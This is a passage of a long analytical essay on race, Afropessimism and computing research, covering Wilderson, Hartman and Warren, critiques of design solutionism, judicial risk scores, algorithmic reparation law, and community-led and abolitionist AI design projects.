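Silva and Oduro say that their results corroborate Wynter's idea of Man, but the results cannot corroborate her historical claim. That claim concerns events such as Sepúlveda's comparison of Indigenous Americans with monkeys and Spain's enslavement of Africans, and the share of safety papers that name Black communities is not evidence about those events.

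That claim can be tested against historical evidence, which already corrects some of Wynter's details. She says that Las Casas's proposal "kick-started" the transatlantic slave trade, but the Spanish Crown began allowing enslaved Africans into its Caribbean colonies more than a decade earlier. She also treats Sepúlveda as having won the argument in practice, although the judges who heard the debate left no known verdict and the authorities refused to let him publish his book. Her account of how Europeans redefined the human could still be right even with these details corrected.

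The counts are more relevant to the claim that Man still shapes what researchers notice, but they support that claim only if they would be less likely without Man's influence. A simple division of labour between safety and ethics research would produce much the same counts. Safety papers would rarely mention race, ethics conferences would publish most research on it, and researchers would call it bias.

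It would help to know whether safety papers name any other groups. Only 11% of them mention harm to people or social groups. If they often name children, women or Americans but never Black people, the omission needs a specific explanation. If they hardly ever name anyone, the omission may reflect a habit of writing about models rather than people. A follower of Wynter could answer that leaving the "human" unnamed is how Man comes to stand for everyone. That may be true, but the papers can't test the theory if naming other groups and naming nobody both count as evidence for it.

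Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Researchers could test this more directly by describing the same failure, with the same number of deaths, to safety specialists and randomly varying who the victims are. If Silva and Oduro are right, specialists should be less likely to call the failure a safety problem when the victims are Black.

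## Can design solve anti-Black racism if Afropessimism is right?

Silva and Oduro want researchers to treat racial harm as a safety problem, which assumes that people can learn to respond to it differently. Sylvia Wynter also thinks people can write a new account of the human. Afropessimists argue that modern society needs Black people to remain outside its idea of the human. If they are right, a designer who builds fairer software in the name of equality or human rights relies on ideas that help cause the harm.

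### Why Wilderson says slavery did not end

In *Afro-pessimism & the End of Redemption* (2016), an essay for The Occupied Times, Frank Wilderson argues that society wants land from Native Americans and consent from workers, but from Black people it wants "the confirmation of human existence". On his account, people know they are human because they are not slaves. A government can return land and an employer can raise wages, but if society gave Black people full standing as humans, everyone else would lose the contrast that defines them.

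Wilderson also distinguishes between kinds of violence. Police may attack striking workers, but the workers can avoid this by going back to work. A slaveholder could whip someone who had done nothing. Wilderson calls this gratuitous violence, and Fermin explains that it describes a person's exposure to harm, whether or not anyone harms them. A Black lawyer whom the police have never stopped is therefore in the same position as a man they stop every week.

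Wilderson defines slavery as a relation between people, so he can say it "did not end in 1865", when the United States abolished it in law. He compares it with colonialism, which can continue after the settlers give up the government. He also denies that there is an earlier condition to restore. He argues that there were Ashanti and Ndebele people before the slave trade, but nobody thought of them all as "Black", so Blackness has never existed apart from slavery.

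### When the law recognised enslaved people

Frank B. Wilderson III's website lists Saidiya Hartman among the writers who share his premise that slavery did not end in the nineteenth century. Her historical work provides the best evidence for the argument. *Scenes of Subjection* (Hartman, 1997) shows that American law often recognised the humanity of enslaved people and used it against them, although many people assume that slavery denied their humanity and that recognising it would have helped to free them. To punish an enslaved person for a crime, for example, a court had to treat them as someone with a will rather than as an object.

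Legal protection was much weaker. In the North Carolina case *State v. Mann* (1829), Mann had hired Lydia, an enslaved woman, from her owner for a year. When he tried to punish her for a minor offence, she ran away, and he shot and wounded her. A lower court convicted him of battery, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision. Judge Ruffin wrote that a master's power had to be absolute to make the slave's submission perfect. He admitted that the rule was harsh but trusted owners' financial interests and their affection for the people they enslaved to restrain them. The court therefore acknowledged that Lydia could inspire and return affection, and gave this as a reason she needed less legal protection.

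Hartman concludes that the law treated an enslaved person as a subject mainly when that person had committed a crime or suffered an injury. Some states had laws against murdering or torturing slaves, but these were almost impossible to enforce because no Black person, enslaved or free, could testify against a white one.

Recognition did not always work this way. *The American Law of Slavery, 1810–1860* quotes a judge who used slaves' criminal responsibility to argue for protecting their lives. If a slave could commit murder and hang for it, he asked, "why then is it not murder to kill a slave?" His argument is a counterexample to any claim that recognition only did harm, although he left slavery itself in place, as Hartman would expect.

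Emancipation extended the pattern. Freed people gained the right to make contracts, but most received no land or compensation, so they had to sell their labour on whatever terms they could get. Those who did not could end up on a chain gang. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery except as punishment for crime. *Except as Punishment for a Crime* (Childs, 2020) reproduces a Maryland newspaper notice from December 1866, a year after the amendment took effect. It advertised the public sale, at the courthouse door in Annapolis, of "a Negro man named Richard Harris" for a term of six months, because a court had held him responsible as a free person and convicted him of larceny.

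Hartman calls emancipation a point of transition between forms of servitude. This is a weaker claim than Wilderson's, because it allows that something changed. A person sold for six months after a conviction suffered a grave injustice, but they were not owned for life and their children did not inherit their status. In the preface to the revised edition of *Scenes of Subjection* (2024), Hartman observes that readers have paid more attention to social death than to the ways enslaved people resisted, such as secret meetings, songs and small acts of sabotage. Peterson (2022) similarly argues in *Pessimism and Assumptive Logics* that Hartman leaves room for alliances between excluded groups, whereas Wilderson rules them out because, in his view, every other group's existence depends on excluding Black people.

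### Warren's case against solutions

The philosopher Calvin Warren applies the argument to remedies. In *Ontological Terror*, Warren (2018) describes an event about the killing of Michael Brown, a Black 18-year-old whom a police officer shot in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. A political scientist told the audience that Black people could change policing if they voted together. A law professor urged them to return to the principles of the Constitution. Warren then said that anti-Blackness had no solution and would last as long as the world did. A woman asked how he dared to tell this to young people.

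Warren mainly objected that the other speakers had proposed to fight anti-Blackness with anti-Black instruments. The Constitution that the law professor admired had counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress, and its ban on slavery contained the exception that let Maryland sell Richard Harris. Landowners later used freedom of contract to trap Black sharecroppers.

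Warren also has a more abstract argument, which starts from the slogan "Black Lives Matter". People who use it seem to reason that human lives matter and Black people are human, so Black lives matter. Warren questions whether Black people are human in the sense this reasoning needs. He means having the standing to make a claim on others just by existing, not being human biologically. He asks why anyone would have to keep repeating the slogan if Black people already had that standing.

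Warren explains this lack by adapting the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's criticism of metaphysics. On this view, Western thinkers try to turn everything into an object that they can classify, calculate and control. They cannot do this with nothingness, which terrifies them. Warren argues that they cope by making Black people stand for nothingness, which gives them something to dominate. In his account, Black people therefore have a function in the world, as a tool does, but no being of their own.

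Warren criticizes what he calls black humanism, whose followers use science, technological innovation and law to measure suffering and argue for equality. They assume that every problem has a solution. He thinks that calculation and control helped make Black people into objects, and that more calculation and control therefore cannot undo this.

### From Warren to contact tracing

*On the Grounds of Solutionism* (Cunningham, Benabdallah and colleagues, 2023) brings this argument into design research in human-computer interaction (HCI). It builds on an existing criticism of "solutionism", the habit of treating every difficulty as something for technology to fix. One of its examples is a networked camera that tells cooks when they depart from a recipe. The camera turns cooking, which people may do for pleasure or to care for someone, into a procedure they can get wrong.

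Cunningham and colleagues question the idea of design as finding solutions to problems. Earlier critics usually wanted designers to choose better problems or admit that some have no final answer. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a designer who proposes a solution decides what the problem was, whose needs count and when the work is finished. If a society already treats Black people's suffering as normal, its designers are likely to leave the causes of that suffering out of the problem, and their solution then makes the conditions it leaves in place look acceptable.

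Their main example is contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. A phone app estimated how close two people had been and for how long. If one later tested positive, the other could receive a warning to isolate. Governments and technology companies argued about whether to store the data centrally or on people's phones, but both sides agreed that the problem was to detect contact.

Suppose the app sends the same warning to an accountant and a care worker. The accountant can work from home on full pay. The care worker has to lift and wash people, so she could not have kept her distance, and she may lose a week's wages if she isolates. The app measured both contacts in the same way, but complying is much harder for her. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Black and brown people were dying at disproportionate rates, and that racialised and low-paid jobs such as care, cleaning and delivery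 often require close contact. Some Black Americans also had reason to distrust health officials who wanted their data, given the history of racist medical experiments.

This is a good criticism of the apps, but it does not show that the pairing of problem and solution caused the harm. The care worker needs sick pay and protective equipment, which are also solutions. Cunningham and colleagues can see what the app's designers missed because their description of the problem is better. An incomplete solution can also do some good. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales had prevented about 284,000 cases by the end of 2020 using one method, and 594,000 using another. The app did not record its users' race, so its data cannot be used to work out how much Black people benefited. That gap supports the complaint about supposedly neutral design,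 but it is not evidence that the app made racism worse.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more damaging example, that of the German scientist Robert Koch, who studied sleeping sickness in East Africa in the early twentieth century. Koch held patients in camps and made them take a drug containing arsenic, although doctors knew it could cause blindness and death. His search for a solution directly harmed Black people. The obvious explanation is that a colonial scientist could experiment on people who had no power to refuse, which leaves open what researchers could do with patients who could refuse.

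### The solution without the problem

Cunningham and colleagues suggest three steps for designers:

1. **Split the problem from the solution.** Designers stop assuming that each problem comes with a solution that would end it.
2. **Examine the problem without a solution.** They study what is wrong without letting the available fixes determine what they see.
3. **Examine the solution without the problem.** They stop assuming that a problem must exist before anyone can make something.

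The researchers think the first two steps would bring only "temporary reprieve", because designers would still work within the same idea of who counts as a person. The third step is meant to go further, and they present it as a question rather than a method.

A solution without a problem is more usefully read as something people create without first identifying a deficiency in someone, since a literal solution has to solve something. For example, residents can make music or cook together without anyone diagnosing their neighbourhood first. Cunningham and colleagues suggest something similar when they replace fixing with "collectively making do, again, and again, and again". A designer could support such activity by providing time, money and tools without asking residents to prove that something is wrong with them.

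But some problems do not depend on how a designer frames them. When Detroit police locked up Robert Williams because of a false face match, he needed someone to let him out, and the third step does not help him.

### Does every remedy fail, or is none final?

Warren's two main claims are that anti-Blackness will last as long as the world and that people have only anti-Black instruments to oppose it with. If both are true, no remedy will end anti-Blackness, but a remedy could still prevent a particular injury or make life better for a long time.

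The health score that Obermeyer and colleagues helped to correct illustrates the difference. The developers used the same kind of data and statistics for both versions. The correction was incomplete because it left unequal access to health care in place, but it would still help sick Black patients whom the old score had missed.

The example is also evidence against the claim about instruments, because a tool's origins do not determine everything people can do with it. The Book of Negroes helped people leave New York even though it used slaveholders' language.

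Warren could answer that anti-Blackness had merely changed its form. He told his audience to expect this, and police forecasting in Los Angeles fits that prediction, because the department introduced a new data-driven programme in the month it dropped PredPol. But he does not say what would count as more than a change of form. He treated continued killing as evidence for his view when he asked the audience why the police were still killing Black youths if things were improving, so a large fall in such killings should count against it. Peterson points out that Afropessimists apply their claim to every case, which leaves no outside case to test it against.

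Warren also mentions infant deaths, and whether these show progress depends on the measure used. According to US government statistics, about 44 of every 1,000 Black infants died before their first birthday in 1960, and about 11 did in 2022. The rate for white infants fell from about 23 to 4.5. A Black infant's risk of death therefore fell by three-quarters, but it rose from about 1.9 to 2.4 times a white infant's risk. The first change can be cited as grounds for optimism and the second for pessimism, but neither can refute a theory whose supporters have not said in advance which measure matters.

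A narrower version, that anti-Blackness only changes form, would be testable, because reducing one harm should then lead to a similar amount of harm elsewhere. Researchers could check whether Detroit's limits on face searches reduced wrongful arrests of Black people overall, or whether officers made just as many by other means. A lasting fall in the total would be evidence against the narrower claim. Warren could still hold that society denies Black people being, but that view would no longer give designers a reason to expect failure.

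### Is the "hopeful path" open to Warren?

Cunningham and colleagues call their proposal a "fragile but hopeful path" and say that Warren's nihilism ultimately fosters hope. This is hard to reconcile with his talk, in which he said that anti-Blackness would remain despite his audience's imagination and political longing. Warren used "temporary reprieve" for the comfort people get from feeling hopeful, but Cunningham and colleagues use it for what their first two steps might achieve, which makes it sound as if he had conceded some practical benefit. They also end by hoping for "just and equitable lives", although Warren counts equality and justice among the goals that humanism has failed to reach.

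According to the publisher's description of *Ontological Terror*, which the distributor Woodslane reprints, Warren urges people to explore ways of existing that do not depend on being. Making things without a problem to solve could be one of these ways, and could bring the two positions closer. But Cunningham and colleagues would have to give up the hope that their designs will bring justice.

They could instead give up Warren's premise. Most of their advice to designers needs only the claim that no product will end racism, which a designer can accept without deciding whether Black people have being. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber said something similar in 1973 about social problems in general, which they called "wicked" and thought people could only re-solve repeatedly.

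### Objections to Afropessimism

O'Donnell thinks Wilderson argues in a circle. Wilderson sees the same underlying violence in slavery, police killings and everyday slights at work, and takes this as a sign that Black people still occupy the position of slaves. But slavery and a slight at work look alike only to someone who already believes that the position has not changed. O'Donnell also objects to an argument based on nineteenth-century courts, which often refused to recognise injuries to enslaved people. The judges were wrong about those people, so their rulings do not show that nobody could injure a Black person then, let alone now.

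Peterson finds a contradiction in the claim that Blackness has no value and yet is the foundation of everyone else's value. Warren's distinction between function and being seems to answer this objection, since a scapegoat can serve an essential function for a group that gives him no standing.

Others object that Afropessimists take slavery in the United States as a model for Black life everywhere. Annie Olaloku-Teriba, whose 2018 article Peterson discusses, argues that they give Black people an essential identity and so obscure how societies create races. Kevin Ochieng Okoth adds in *The Flatness of Blackness* (2020) that they lose sight of African anti-colonial movements. In Lagos, for example, both the police and the people they stop are nearly all Black, so one would need to know about money, politics and region to explain whom officers stop.

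Wilderson replies that the consensus against Africans began long before the United States existed, with Arab slave traders in 625 and Europeans in 1452. This answers the charge that he considers only one country, but it requires a great deal of historical evidence, and even Fermin, who is sympathetic, warns against taking the 625 date for granted. A worldwide contempt for Africans also cannot explain why an officer in Lagos stops one African and not another.

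Marxists object that Afropessimism leaves out class. O'Donnell worries that wealthy Black professionals could present their disappointments as the suffering of all Black people. For the care worker with the contact-tracing app, the most useful change might be sick pay, which would help her white colleagues too.

Afropessimists answer that economic interest cannot explain violence that profits nobody. They could add that money does not fully protect Black people. In 2019 Emily Petersen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Black women with a college degree were 5.2 times as likely to die of pregnancy-related causes as white women with one. Education is only a rough measure of class, but a gap that large is a reason not to reduce race to class. The gap does not establish that the definition of the human is the cause, since unequal treatment in hospitals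 could also produce it.

The woman who confronted Warren was objecting to nihilism, the belief that nothing people do will make a difference. Her worry is practical because the theory has spread well beyond universities; AAIHS's *Afropessimism's Contributions to Black Studies* mentions activist circles and high school debating. Warren accepts the word "nihilistic" and replies that false hope also does harm when solutions keep failing. He is right that a discouraging belief may be true. But people who wrongly believe that nothing can work will not try things that would have worked, so a claim that can do such harm needs better evidence than a list of past failures.

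The philosopher Lewis Gordon's objection to Afropessimism may be the most useful one for designers. In *Thoughts on Afropessimism* (2018), he asks why the attitudes of anti-Black racists should decide what the social world is. Black people also recognise one another as parents, friends, rivals and colleagues. A society may try to deny them standing without succeeding everywhere. Jared Sexton says that civil society has no place for this social life, but Gordon argues that it is already part of society.

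### Black Twitter and Afro-skepticism

In *The Illumination of Black Twitter*, André Brock develops a related idea of Gordon's, that being a problem is different from having problems. Brock, who studies race and digital culture, found that early research on the "digital divide" treated Black people as a problem. Studies repeatedly described them as too poor, unskilled, illiterate or badly connected to take part in the information society. The skilled computer users Brock knew did not fit this description.

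Black Twitter, the loose network of Black users that Brock first came across in 2009, made that skill visible. Black users used Twitter for jokes, argument and shared cultural references as well as politics, though its designers had not built it with them in mind. Brock considers anti-Blackness "necessary but insufficient" for describing Black life, because people who look only for oppression and resistance will miss what Black people do for pleasure. Black Twitter is also plausibly a solution without a problem, since its users made something valuable without anyone first defining what they lacked.

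Brock's evidence does not refute Sexton, who could reply that this social life took place on a platform other people owned. Its users had little say when Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and changed it. But the example shows that a designer who has learned from Afropessimism what threatens Black people may still know very little about what they enjoy or do well.

*Blackness and AI*, a chapter of the book *Technoskepticism*, proposes "Afro-skepticism" as a theory of Black technology between Afropessimism and Black optimism. An Afro-skeptic expects new technology to exploit Black people, because so much earlier technology did. The chapter compares the plantation ledgers that recorded enslaved people's output with the "pick rates" Amazon uses to measure its warehouse workers. But an Afro-skeptic also leaves room for joy, hope and play, and takes time to examine a technology before refusing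 it or accepting it on conditions.

This is more practical than Warren's position, because people can change their decision based on what they learn about a system. Someone could refuse a police face search and accept a program that transcribes Black speakers accurately. But the chapter does not say what the conditions are or who sets them when Black people disagree.

The chapter also asks what AI would be like if its makers started from Blackness, using data about everyday Black life instead of records of oppression. Elsewhere it celebrates the parts of Black life that stay "off the record". These aims conflict, because a model can learn from a family cookout only if someone records it, and a company could then sell the recording. An Afro-skeptic might reasonably prefer to keep some kinds of joy out of the data.

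### Afropessimism and prison abolition

Prison abolitionists share much of this suspicion of repair, but they object to particular institutions, which people built and can replace. They can therefore say what success would look like, such as fewer prisoners or a neighbourhood that deals with violence without the police. Warren offers no such measure, because he expects anti-Blackness to survive any change in institutions.

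Wilderson's position is harder to classify. O'Donnell notes that Wilderson grants in one passage that people could overcome social death, since other people's violence and imagination created it. But Wilderson says this would mean burning down the ship or the plantation from the inside, meaning destroying the whole order that separates humans from slaves. Abolitionists want to build alternatives while they dismantle prisons, whereas Wilderson does not describe anything to build in the meantime.

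In Miami, Yeshimabeit Milner and a team of mothers carried out a survey about childbirth that led to changes at the hospital. If Wilderson is right, those changes left the position of Black people in society untouched, whereas if the abolitionists are right, they were a small part of building something better. The mothers could decide that the survey was worth doing without settling that disagreement, because a safer birth matters to the family either way.

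## What do these frameworks tell researchers to build, and what to refuse?

Milner and the mothers in Miami could decide what to ask other families about childbirth. But in most research on race and computing, a university, company or government agency picks the question, and Black people supply data or test the product. Four practical programmes try to change this.

| Programme | Who decides | What it produces | Results so far |
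|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Researchers, sometimes after organisers object | A declined study, or one with a different subject | Models that predict what judges do |
| Algorithmic reparation | Unsettled | A principle for redesigning or scrapping systems | Arguments and reimagined cases |
| Community-led and Afrofuturist design | Black founders in some projects, researchers in others | Products, online communities and imagined futures | Accounts from makers and participants |
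| Tools for abolitionist groups | Researchers and practitioners | A way to rate language models | A list of values and wanted uses |

### Declining a study

Chelsea Barabas, who spent six years working on data projects about the US criminal justice system, describes two kinds of refusal in *Refusal in Data Ethics* (2022). In "refusal as resistance", researchers reject a project's goal, categories or assumptions. In "refusal as re-centering the margins", they use their skills and resources to support people who are already organising. Barabas also borrows Ruha Benjamin's idea of secondhand refusal. A defendant usually cannot keep their record out of a risk score, but a data scientist can decline to build the score.

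Barabas's team was negotiating for access to a state's court records when an official suggested using them to evaluate electronic monitoring. The team considered agreeing because the study might have led to the data it wanted, but first consulted James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against electronic monitoring. He pointed to a widely cited study that had matched people with and without monitors on 122 characteristics, but not on employment, housing or the strictness of the supervising officer, which Kilgore considered among the most important influences on reoffending. The team turned the project down, mainly because the court's records would have hidden the harm that monitors do.

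This was a good scientific reason as well as a political one, since researchers who record only missed court dates and re-arrests cannot find out whether someone lost a job because of a monitor. But the objection applies only to relying on those records, and researchers could still study monitors by interviewing the people who wear them.

Barabas also supports the bail funds that opposed a Harvard trial in 2020. The trial tested whether having a lawyer at a first court appearance made release more likely. Katy Naples-Mitchell, also at Harvard, argued that research had already shown that lawyers help, and that the trial's money should pay for more of them while Covid-19 was spreading through jails. Her argument is strong if a court could have given everyone a lawyer. If there were too few lawyers, choosing defendants by lottery would not have reduced the number who got one, and the results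 might have persuaded the state to pay for more.

Barabas doubts that proving harm leads to change. The health score and the gender classifiers are counterexamples, because companies worked on both after researchers measured the problem. But neither case involved police or courts, Barabas's main concern.

### A risk score for judges

Researchers can also refuse by changing the subject of a study. In 2016 Barabas's team planned a platform for checking the accuracy and bias of pretrial risk scores, and invited community organisers to help design it. The organisers declined, saying the main problem was that such scores covered only defendants, when the same court records could show how judges behaved.

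Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) accepted the criticism and built a score for judges. It predicted a judge's "Failure to Adhere" to the US Constitution, whereas scores for defendants often predict "Failure to Appear" in court. Their paper, *Studying up*, takes its idea and title from anthropologists, who use the phrase for research on people with power.

*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains how the team defined this failure. In the jurisdiction the team studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person was still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore counted a bail decision as a failure if it left someone in jail for more than 48 hours. It also searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education, because courts collect such facts about defendants but not about judges.

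The best model scored 79% on the area under the curve. Given one decision that led to long detention and one that did not, it would rate the first as riskier 79% of the time. The team called this a substantial improvement on scores for defendants, citing 66.4% for one such score and 65% for COMPAS. The comparison is unfair because the COMPAS figure measures something else, accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are right. Predicting a judge's decision is also a different task from predicting what a defendant will do over several months.

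The 48-hour rule has weaknesses too. A judge may have lawful grounds to detain someone for longer, and a judge who hears more serious cases will probably detain more people. Re-arrest is an imperfect sign of crime for similar reasons, so the judge score is a good argument even if it would work poorly in practice. Anyone who thinks it unfair to rate judges by marital status has to explain why courts may rate defendants by it.

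The MIT Media Lab describes *Judicial Risk Assessment* as a "speculative project". The researchers had first obtained the court records for a study of bail decisions, but that study was paused when the state decided that asking questions about judges was too politically risky. Researchers who study powerful people may need those people's permission to get the data.

Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, avoided this problem by using public data on 57,080 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017. Their tool estimates a defendant's risk of receiving an unusually long sentence. The first model uses facts that the law treats as relevant, such as the offence and criminal record, to estimate the range of sentences for similar cases, and flags any sentence in the top 10% of that range. The second model uses facts that should not matter,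 including the defendant's race, the location of the court and the party of the president who appointed the judge, to predict whether a sentence will be flagged.

Of 100 defendants with the same relevant facts, the first model would flag about ten. If judges considered only those facts, neither race nor location would help predict which ten. In practice, Meyer and colleagues' tool predicts long sentences about as well as pretrial and parole tools predict what defendants will do. Meyer and colleagues suggest that defence lawyers could use their tool to prepare, or that it could prompt a judge to review a case more carefully.

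The tool takes the charge and criminal record as given. If a prosecutor charges a Black defendant more severely than a white one for the same conduct, the first model will treat the longer sentence as normal. The tool therefore detects unfairness at sentencing but not earlier in the case.

In both projects, researchers still built the tool. The organisers of CourtWatch MA, a project that began in 2018, set their own goals for observing courts in Massachusetts. Volunteers had to record bail decisions with pen and paper because the courts banned phones and computers. Barabas and other technical volunteers helped put the notes into a database. The work was tedious and would win them little credit as scientists, but the organisers needed it.

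In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias observe that people often discuss refusal from the standpoint of designers and policymakers. The Massachusetts Bail Fund is an example of refusal by a group that holds data. When Barabas's team proposed studies using the fund's records, its director said the fund would not share them unless the researchers were accountable for their use. Barabas reports that the team's questions improved as a result.

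### Weighting a system to repair past harm

Refusal can stop a harmful project, but many algorithmic systems will still distribute jobs, loans and services. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that such systems should help make up for past discrimination. They object to "algorithmic idealism", their term for the assumption that society mostly rewards merit and that developers need only remove prejudice and statistical errors.

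The conference version of *Algorithmic Reparation* gives the example of recruitment software that Amazon developed in 2014. The company left out applicants' gender, but the program learned from ten years of records in which most employees were men. It gave lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college or belonged to a women's organisation. Amazon tried to fix the program, but it kept using other signs of gender, and the company eventually retired it.

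Davis and colleagues would replace equal treatment with equity, meaning that people receive resources according to need and past disadvantage. They write that a reparative system "assumes and leverages bias". Suppose a city has one home-repair grant left and scores applicants' need out of 100. Applicant A scores 70, and the city once kept A's family out of a neighbourhood because they were Black. Applicant B scores 75 and has no such history. Under equal treatment B gets the grant, but a reparative rule that adds ten points for the family's exclusion raises A's score to 80, so A gets it instead.

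If the rule added only three points, B would still win, so someone has to decide how much weight to give past harm relative to present need. B might reasonably object to losing out because of a wrong that the city committed. The city could answer that it owes A's family a debt, or it could fund a separate programme so that B does not lose out.

This example is easier than most because the city harmed a known family. Courts usually expect reparations to connect a particular wrongdoer to a particular victim. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement because discrimination often works through many institutions at once. This lets them address more harm but makes it harder to say who owes what. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means and considers different approaches to housing. A city might compensate the families it excluded,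 or it might build a fairer housing system for everyone.

In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) develop the argument at book length and hold that algorithmic fairness perpetually fails. The corrected health score is evidence against this, because it would send more help to Black patients whom the health system had underserved. That is much of what a reparative system should do, although the new score still compares patients by the same rule.

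### What anti-discrimination law permits

That distinction matters in law. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex, so an employer could not add ten points to every Black applicant's score. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed a company and a union to reserve half the places on a training scheme for Black workers temporarily, to correct a clear imbalance. But the court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions makes it doubtful that the present judges would decide the same way.

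Governments face a stricter test, under which they must show that a racial preference serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court has accepted remedies for specific, identified discrimination, but in 1989 it rejected general discrimination in society as a sufficient reason. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) considers affirmative action in sentencing algorithms. A court that lowered the risk scores of all Black defendants would have to meet this test, and would probably fail if it could cite only the country's history.

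Developers have more freedom when they change what a system measures. They can usually test its results by race, remove an input that does not predict what it should, or measure illness instead of cost. The city in the example would face less legal risk if it gave points for a documented exclusion rather than for race, though a judge might ask whether it had chosen that criterion as a substitute for race. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group, but only when the candidates are equally qualified and the employer considers each case separately. Much of what Davis and colleagues propose would therefore need a change in the law, or a programme that repairs particular wrongs without sorting people by race.

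### Design that starts from Black life

Afrofuturism is a movement in art and thought that imagines Black futures, often through science and technology, and connects them with the Black past. Kirsten Bray and Christina Harrington have brought it into speculative design, in which people invent future products as a way to discuss what they want. Tawanna Dillahunt and colleagues used it with working-class residents of Detroit to imagine alternative economies. Yolanda Rankin, who worked with Black women on game design, argues that researchers should treat Black designers as "agents of knowledge" rather than objects of study.

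Harrington also helped to study existing products. In *For Us By Us*, Egede, Coney and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people in the United States and Canada who had created technology or online resources to support Black life. Not all of these creators were Black. The researchers asked them why they had started their projects, how they designed them and what "the Black experience" meant to them. The paper's title comes from a clothing brand and expresses the idea that a community should make its own products.

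The interviewees described four purposes: survival, staying connected, cultural significance and joy. These give designers aims beyond correcting bias and fit André Brock's complaint that researchers overlook what Black people do for pleasure. But the study relied on people who had managed to make something, so it provides less evidence about projects that failed for lack of money. It also records the makers' views, which may differ from their users'.

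Black founders can decide what their products are for, a power workshop participants usually lack. Researchers may ask residents to imagine and draw a safer neighbourhood, then publish the drawings without changing the city's plans. The residents may enjoy the workshop and influence the paper, but they have no power over what anyone builds.

### Consultation without authority

In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), including Harrington, looked for this problem across research on generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other media. They compared 91 research papers with 28 public sources, including news articles, opinion pieces and reports from research organisations. For each, they recorded the problem described, the cause given, the moral judgement made and the remedy recommended.

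| Remedy recommended | Public sources (of 28) | Research papers (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Reform how developers build AI | 12 (43%) | 78 (86%) |
| Regulate AI | 13 (46%) | 5 (5%) |
| Expand access to AI | 6 (21%) | 5 (5%) |
| Resist AI | 6 (21%) | 3 (3%) |

The two groups also explained harm differently. Of the public sources, 25 attributed it to present-day systemic bias and 21 to historical bias, with many naming both. Of the papers, 55 attributed it to biased training data and 30 gave no cause. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who trace harm only to the data will tend to recommend better data.

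Only 14 papers involved Black communities directly. Smith and colleagues conclude that in every case communities were consulted within a process someone else controlled, "participatory in method but not in authority". Three papers treated community members as sources of knowledge rather than only as subjects, and in two of them that knowledge shaped the research design. Those two are hard to reconcile with the conclusion, unless communities can shape a study without controlling it.

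The counts have other weaknesses. The text says that no paper recommended regulation, but the table of results lists five that did. Opinion writers are freer to discuss history and law than researchers reporting a test of a language model, so some of the difference comes from the type of writing. The finding about authority depends on what each paper reported, and a paper may not mention who could have stopped the project. Interviews with participants would give better evidence.

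Even so, only 14 of 91 papers on generative AI and Black people involved Black communities, which is low by any definition of authority. Smith and colleagues found that the public sources mostly asked legislators, employers and developers to protect Black people, and did not propose that Black people govern the technology.

### A language model for restorative justice

Abolitionists need ways to respond to harm without police or prisons. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, are designing a system based on a language model to support practitioners of two such approaches, restorative and transformative justice. In restorative justice, a facilitator brings together those who were harmed and those who harmed them to agree on how to repair the damage. Transformative justice also tries to change the conditions that led to the harm.

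The researchers first interviewed nine practitioners in the United States, aged 27 to 64, with nearly 100 years of combined experience. Seven were people of colour, four of them Black. Six of the nine then joined the researchers for a "dreaming session". The researchers presented their interview findings for the practitioners to check and gave a short introduction to AI. The practitioners split into three groups, and each group imagined how technology might help them mediate a fictional conflict. They ended by discussing which features mattered most.

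From this work the researchers drew six principles, such as "Violence creates more violence" and "We can't spread what we don't practise". They turned these into 12 values for rating a model's answers. Raters would check, for example, whether an answer:

- avoids words such as "punishment" and "should"
- considers differences in power
- assumes that everyone involved can take responsibility
- encourages practitioners to notice their own biases and limits
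- recognises when the police or a university office might make matters worse

The practitioners wanted help with seven tasks: producing educational material, gathering background information, preparing agendas and other documents, recording sessions, analysing them for feedback, talking through difficult sessions afterwards, and compiling statistics about their work. One said funders ask how many people a project has helped and whether it has reduced reoffending.

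These uses give the model a minor role, but two of them still affect the people in the room. A transcript might record someone admitting to a crime, and a prosecutor might try to obtain it. Legal protection for such conversations varies between states, so a group would need to address this risk before recording. The request for statistics also conflicts with Barabas's criticism of reoffending rates, which measure almost nothing about how people live after prison.

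Wang and colleagues next planned to run each prompt ten times on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Raters would choose the better of two answers, score each answer on every value and mark the words that supported their scores. The researchers would prefer the simplest and most accessible model that met the practitioners' needs, because many groups like theirs have little money.

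The method gives practitioners unusual influence, since the researchers judge models by the practitioners' values. But the researchers set out to build a system with a language model in it, and do not say whether the practitioners could have chosen to have no such system. People who had taken part in restorative or transformative justice processes as the harmed or responsible party had no separate role, although three of the four researchers had experience of such processes. The ratings also measure only text. A model could avoid the word "should" and still give advice that pressures someone to forgive.

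### Earl's proposal for Black colleges

Before this project, *Towards an Abolitionist AI* (Earl, 2021) proposed historically Black colleges and universities as a larger home for abolitionist computing. These institutions teach 9% of Black undergraduates in the United States but produce 37% of Black graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Earl, a computer scientist, describes them as places where Black students can work without having to justify their presence.

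He wants them to hold meetings and conferences on abolitionist computing, develop tools that communities can use to audit software, and build archives and models that meet local needs. He also wants ethics courses to teach students how to decide what not to build. The colleges have the law, health and social science departments that this work would require.

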